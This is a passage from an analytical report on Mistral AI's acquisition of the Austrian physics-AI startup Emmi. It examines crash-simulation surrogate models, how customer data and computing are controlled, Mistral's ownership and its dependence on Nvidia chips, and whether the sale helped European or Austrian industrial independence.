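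These advantages have limits. Anyone can generate crash data with OpenRadioss, and Siemens can't withdraw the versions that Altair has already released. The most relevant simulations also belong to manufacturers, not vendors. In BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations*, Franz Decker, the company's chief information officer, says that BMW contributes the engineering data and Mistral the ability to train models. An Ansys or Siemens licence doesn't normally give the vendor access to a manufacturer's data.

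Large manufacturers often use different vendors' solvers for airflow and crashes, and sometimes several for the same problem. An independent supplier has no reason to favour one vendor. PhysicsX found that training on data from three solvers made some predicted fields slightly less accurate but raised the score for ranking unfamiliar PXNetCar designs by drag from 0.77 to 0.81. Solver vendors could build such models too, but they might be reluctant to support a competitor's program or reduce the number of simulations customers pay for.

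### What Mistral can offer instead

Mistral sells physics models as part of a wider platform, so a manufacturer could use one supplier for an assistant that reads crash reports, an agent that changes the design and a surrogate model that tests the change. Mistral's engineers could also adapt all three to work together.

Mistral's language models are a smaller advantage than they seem, because PhysicsX or Siemens can rent one from another AI company or download one with open weights, including Mistral Large 3. Nvidia has already reworked PhysicsNeMo into libraries for AI agents, according to Scientific Computing World's *Nvidia expands agent toolkit with PhysicsNeMo and CUDA-X for autonomous engineering*. Mistral has not yet shown that its combination of language and physics models works better.

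Mistral runs its models on the customer's premises, unlike suppliers that offer only a cloud service. Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo toolkit also runs on the customer's own GPUs. For most carmakers, the practical difference between the two is probably that Mistral sends engineers to prepare the data and train the model, while PhysicsNeMo users do this themselves.

Open weights could be Mistral's clearest advantage in crash simulation. Luminary publishes its crash data for non-commercial use only, so a carmaker would need Luminary's permission to develop products with the data. If Crashtral's licence allows commercial use, its weights would let a carmaker start from a model trained on eight vehicles instead of one. But that licence could also let rivals such as Siemens or PhysicsX fine-tune Crashtral for the same carmakers, and Siemens could build it into software that the carmakers' crash engineers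 already use.

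## Does the purchase make European industry more independent?

The purchase makes European industry slightly more independent at best. Manufacturers get a European physics AI supplier large enough for big projects. But Emmi was already European, and its models still run on American chips.

### The case for betting on factories

American companies lead in general chatbots. Mistral and its supporters argue that Europe should instead build on its manufacturers and the engineering data they have collected over decades. Industriemagazin's *Mistral AI*, an Austrian article about the deal, argues that Europe's chance lies in mechanical engineering and production rather than in chatbots. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the company's conference in May that AI already worked well for office workers and programmers, but that other engineers were "underserved" (VentureBeat, 2026).

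The data are valuable partly because they are private. An American AI company can't find BMW's crash simulations on the internet, and BMW is unlikely to give them to a supplier that might reuse them. Mistral offers to train models on such data inside the manufacturer's data centre. Manufacturers could do the work themselves, but ING analyst Jan Frederik Slijkerman said it was probably easier for ASML to develop AI products through a partnership, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025).

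The Next Web adds that Europe's industrial customers have long been comfortable paying domestic technology suppliers. It considers physics AI a market Mistral can defend against American labs, which have so far focused on consumers and business software.

One problem with this argument is that Europe's engineering data sit in separate archives, many belonging to competitors. Crashtral's largest version beat single-vehicle models because it learned from eight vehicles, so a model trained on simulations from both BMW and Stellantis might be better still. But a supplier can't simply combine its customers' data if it leaves each customer's data where they are. The companies could train a shared model by exchanging only updates to its parameters, although these can reveal something about the data. Mistral does not seem to have announced such a project. For now, each manufacturer benefits mainly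 from its own archive, which an American supplier could also use if the manufacturer let it.

Mistral calls its approach "sovereign" AI. Its September funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, defines this as control over data, models, computing and the systems a customer has in use. The definition leaves out who owns the supplier and who makes the chips, and Mistral's claim to independence is weakest on the chips. A fuller test has to cover both, along with who controls the customer's data, where the computing happens and where the supplier's software comes from.

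### Who controls the data?

A manufacturer keeps full control of its data if the model runs on its own computers without a connection to the supplier. This is easy with physics AI because one GPU is enough for a prediction. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says that most of the company's customers already run its models in "their own data centers and cloud environments". The cloud environments could include space rented from Amazon or Microsoft, so some of these customers may not run the models on site.

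Customers who use Mistral's servers instead can choose to have their data processed in Europe or the United States. The data then stay in that region, except for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors. A carmaker with unreleased designs would want to know who those subcontractors are.

The supplier's nationality can matter because, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in Europe. The law may also cover European companies that do business in the United States, and Mistral has an office in San Francisco. But if the manufacturer runs the model on its own disconnected server, the supplier doesn't have the data to hand over, whatever its nationality.

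An American product can therefore pass this test too. Nvidia's free toolkit runs on the customer's own GPUs, and Microsoft and Mistral (2026) promise that customers will be able to run Mistral's models on Microsoft's software in "fully disconnected" environments. A European supplier adds engineers who prepare the data on site and work for a company based in the EU. Some manufacturers, especially in defence, may insist on that. Emmi could have offered the same before the sale, but only to a few customers at once, because it had little more than 30 staff.

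### Where the computing happens

Mistral trains its own models in Europe. It trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in data centres it operates. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. So a European company can train a very large language model without renting an American cloud, although it needs American hardware.

The plans are much bigger than what Mistral has today. VentureBeat describes a €4 billion programme for data centres in France and Sweden, with 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, by 2030. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) adds a site at Fouju:

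| Site | Capacity | Purpose and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | 40 MW | Training, since early 2026 |
| Les Ulis, near Paris | 10 MW | Inference, planned for late 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | Not given | Development through 2027 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | 96 MW, later up to 200 MW | Training and customers' models, from early 2028 |

VentureBeat says Les Ulis will open in the third quarter of 2026, while Techzine expects it to open a year later. Even with the first two sites running, Mistral would have 5% of its one-gigawatt target for 2030. The three French sites would reach 250 MW at full size, so Mistral still needs sites for most of the gigawatt.

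According to La Clé Publique, Reuters described Mistral's 2027 target as *securing* 200 MW by the end of that year. This is easier than having 200 MW in operation, because Mistral can do it by signing contracts. The capacity in operation at the end of 2027 could be far lower, since Fouju will not open until 2028.

To finance the expansion, Mistral sells capacity in advance. Customers buy "European Compute Units", which they can later spend on any of its computing products. The first five customers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the IT services firm Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that they commit for around five years and can't leave early. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's promise that customers are "never locked into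 a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". Customers that sign reduce their dependence on American clouds by becoming more dependent on Mistral.

Stanciuc also points out that ASML is both a customer and an investor, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company. The same applies to some extent to Caisse des Dépôts, because the French state holds a stake in Mistral through the public investment bank Bpifrance.

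Physics AI needs very little of this capacity. If the 40 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel are meant for the 13,800 GPUs that Mistral ordered for the site, each GPU draws about 2.9 kW, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, training Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs would have drawn about 11 MW, while fine-tuning Crashtral on four would draw about 12 kW. A carmaker could therefore keep its physics AI in Europe even if Mistral never built another data centre. The gigawatt matters for language models and for agents that would operate the engineering software.

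### Microsoft as a tenant

In July Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's GPU capacity in Europe, in a deal worth billions of dollars. Eight days before the announcement, *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reported Mistral's view that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms rather than sell it to American technology giants.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Microsoft's share will run on thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, which VentureBeat mentions only for a site in Sweden. Mistral also keeps control of the machines, which it wouldn't if Microsoft built its own data centre in France. But European manufacturers can't use a GPU while Microsoft is using it. When Mistral launched its computing business in 2025, it argued that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be limited to "two or three powerful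 companies". It still owns the infrastructure, but now depends on Microsoft, one of the world's most powerful companies, to help pay for it.

La Clé Publique takes a more favourable view because European industrial projects often lack a large customer before construction is finished, and Microsoft gives Mistral one. If the contract makes it easier to borrow and build, Europe could end up with more capacity under European control than it would have without Microsoft. That depends on how much of the capacity Microsoft takes and for how long, which neither company has disclosed.

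### Who owns Mistral?

Mistral is under European control but has many investors from outside Europe. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion for an 11% stake and became the main shareholder, according to École polytechnique (2025). The round raised €1.7 billion and valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Columbia Gorge News reported that Mistral said at the time its founders together kept majority control.

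A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round with the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the valuation nearly doubled in twelve months. However, the new valuation includes the €3 billion raised, so existing shares gained only about 54%.

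Investors in the round received about 14% (3/21) of the company. Without buying more shares, ASML would have gone from 11% to 9.4%. It did take part in the round, so its stake is probably larger. ASML is probably still the largest outside shareholder, because Samsung would have needed to provide about €2 billion of the €3 billion to reach even 9.4%.

It is less certain that the founders still have a majority. If their voting power fell in proportion to their ownership stake, they would have needed at least 58% of the votes before the round to keep a majority. Many startups give founders extra votes per share, which would protect their control. Mistral did not repeat the claim about majority control in its September announcement.

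The American shareholders include Nvidia, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, and Salesforce's investment arm. Funds managed by BlackRock joined in September. The Decoder also lists Microsoft among Mistral's backers. Minority investors like these can't normally direct the company, though they may be able to block certain decisions. They will want to sell their shares one day, on the stock market or to a buyer. France can block non-European takeovers of companies in sensitive technologies, including AI.

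By a strict standard of ownership, the purchase made Emmi less European. Its four known venture investors came from Vienna and Paris, while its new parent has shareholders in Silicon Valley and Seoul. But a 17-month-old startup backed by venture capital was likely to be sold at some point, and the buyer could have been American. Mistral also promises open weights for Crashtral, which would give manufacturers some protection if the owner later changed.

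Through the Scaleup Europe Fund, public money now helps to finance Mistral, which owns Emmi. The European Commission set up the fund of roughly €5 billion, managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral's policy paper for Europe also calls for public and private investment in "homegrown AI infrastructure". Even so, a South Korean company led Mistral's funding round. The Kronen Zeitung's *Mistral sammelt drei Mrd. Euro für Expansion ein* (2026) commented that Europe was catching up in the global AI race, "at least a little".

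### Chips, software and solvers

Mistral depends almost completely on Nvidia for chips. In March it borrowed $830 million to buy the 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Nvidia will also supply the chips for the Microsoft deal. Mistral's engineering work will depend on Nvidia's software too, because the company plans to speed up its simulation and training programs with Nvidia's CUDA-X and Warp libraries. These libraries are written for Nvidia's hardware, so relying on them makes it harder to switch to other chips later.

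Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, said when he joined the group of advance buyers that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe". Mistral can't meet that standard. La Clé Publique proposes a less demanding one, under which a country needs enough capacity and alternatives to be able to choose, even if it doesn't make every transistor itself. It sees a considerable difference between importing chips and also having to rent nearly all computing from foreign cloud companies. That distinction is sensible, because a company with GPUs in its own building can keep using them if relations with the supplier break down, while a cloud provider can switch off a customer within minutes. But the choice of chips remains narrow, since AMD, the main alternative to Nvidia for such work, is also American.

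The United States has already come close to using this dependence. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Austria but not France, Germany or Sweden. It dropped the rule that May, before the caps applied. Under such a rule, Emmi could have found it easier to get chips as part of a French company than on its own.

Europe has some leverage in return. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. European governments could use this in negotiations, but it doesn't help Mistral directly. ASML can't withhold machines from its customers to get Mistral better terms, and the United States already has a say in where ASML may sell.

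Solvers are less of a problem because several major ones, including those from Siemens and Dassault Systèmes, are European, and Mistral used a free one to generate Crashtral's training data. But a carmaker that uses LS-DYNA, which the American company Synopsys owns, would still need it after buying a surrogate.

A surrogate trained on years of LS-DYNA results could even make it harder to leave that solver. If crash models perform as badly on unfamiliar simulations as PhysicsX's aerodynamic models did, a carmaker that switched solvers would have to rerun part of its archive before it could trust its surrogate again. But if the surrogate replaced most routine runs, the carmaker could buy fewer solver licences and pay the American vendor less.

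### One small team, and the wrong race?

Emmi brought a little over 30 people to Mistral, which had about 1,000 employees by VentureBeat's count. A team this small can't make European industry independent. The purchase also didn't create a new supplier. It folded one of several European companies in this field into Mistral, and PhysicsX in London and Neural Concept in Switzerland were already larger businesses. Manufacturers gain from the deal only if Emmi's researchers achieve more inside Mistral than they would have outside it. They finished Crashtral about six months after the sale. Emmi could have afforded the training simulations on its own, but it would have had a harder time reaching so many large carmakers so quickly.

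A more serious objection is that focusing on industrial AI is a retreat from the competition to build the best general models. The Next Web writes that Mistral can dominate specialised fields in Europe while leaving that competition to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If general models prove most important in engineering too, specialisation won't protect European companies for long. An agent that changes a car's finite element model has to understand the engineer's request, write code and notice its own mistakes. Surrogates only provide a quick test of the result. A carmaker that finds an American model much better at those other tasks would want to combine it with Crashtral, and would then depend on an American company for the model that makes the decisions.

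Mistral denies that it has given up on frontier models, meaning the most capable general ones. It says the money from September will significantly expand its research on them, and it presents Mistral Large 4 as one. In May its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said this model would be more capable in fluid dynamics and computer-aided design, according to VentureBeat. So Mistral wants to use its general models for engineering rather than replace them with surrogates. But it has also opened its platform to models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. This gives customers more choice, and models with open weights can run in Europe regardless of who trained them. It also suggests that Mistral doesn't expect its own models to be the best for every task.

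Specialisation may be a reasonable choice for a company with Mistral's means. It aimed for €1 billion in revenue in 2026, a quarter of what its data centre programme alone will cost. American rivals can spend far more on training general models. A crash surrogate costs little to train, and European carmakers have the data and expertise it needs. The danger is treating success with surrogates as a substitute for good general models.

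### Did Austria sell too early?

Austria had Emmi AI, a promising company, for less than a year and a half before a foreign buyer took it over. Othmar Walser of Bregenz complained about such takeovers in a letter to Vorarlberger Nachrichten (*Leserbrief*, 2026) after an American contract chipmaker bought Photeon Technologies, another Austrian firm. He asked why Austria didn't have enough money to finance such ideas itself when Europeans keep so much in savings accounts that lose value. Without domestic financing, he wrote, investors from the United States and Asia would take the profits from the work of Austrian employees.

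Emmi's case is milder because the buyer was European, but it raises the same question about financing. Emmi had raised €15 million, and its competitor PhysicsX raised $300 million the month after the sale. Emmi could hardly have kept up on its own without a much larger round, and there is no sign that Austrian investors were ready to provide one.

Austrian officials have presented the sale as a success. Invest in Austria describes Emmi as having gone from university spin-off to lucrative exit, and Leaders League counts the sale among the largest ever of an Austrian technology startup. According to APA-OTS, the economy minister's visit in July was part of the work on Industrial Strategy 2035, the government's plan to return Austria to the world's ten leading industrial nations. During the visit, the minister expressed concern about how to move research into industry faster and keep the resulting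 growth and jobs in Austria.

Part of that value may stay. Startupbusiness reports that Brandstetter expected the workforce to grow from 30 to 50 people, and Linz became an official Mistral office. The founders and Austrian funds also probably received part of the price in Mistral shares, so they would share in future profits. The funds can invest their cash proceeds in other startups. In *Investor über KI* (Dax, 2026), Oliver Holle, who heads Emmi's investor Speedinvest, explained why Europe still had a chance in AI. He had just profited from the sale, but he also helps decide where that money goes next.

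Still, the 50 jobs are planned but not guaranteed. Mistral can decide in Paris where to put new researchers, and its large investment in Munich shows that it won't put all of them in Linz. Austria also lost the chance that Emmi would become a big company with its headquarters, management and taxes in Linz. That chance was probably small, but Austria will never have such a company if its startups are always sold at this stage.

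For Europe as a whole, takeovers like this one may be necessary. The Next Web reports that advocates of European AI sovereignty have been pushing for this kind of merger between companies from different member states. When ASML invested in Mistral in 2025, Jean-Baptiste Bouzige, founder of the French data company Ekimetrics, told AFP that nobody could compete in this sector "while remaining strictly French" and that Europe was the right scale. This applies even more strongly to Austria, which has about nine million people. The Gulf Times reports that Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, a Mistral investor, called ASML's investment a "blueprint" for other European industrial suppliers.

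Concentrating so much in one company is also risky. Industriemagazin warns that Europe's bet on AI could end in a dangerous fall and mentions Northvolt, the Swedish battery maker. Northvolt had support from public lenders and from European carmakers, which invested in it and ordered its batteries, much as ASML has invested in Mistral and orders computing capacity from it. Northvolt fell behind on production, BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden the following year. If Mistral's data centre plans failed in a similar way, the physics AI team could be lost too, even though it needs hardly any of the capacity.
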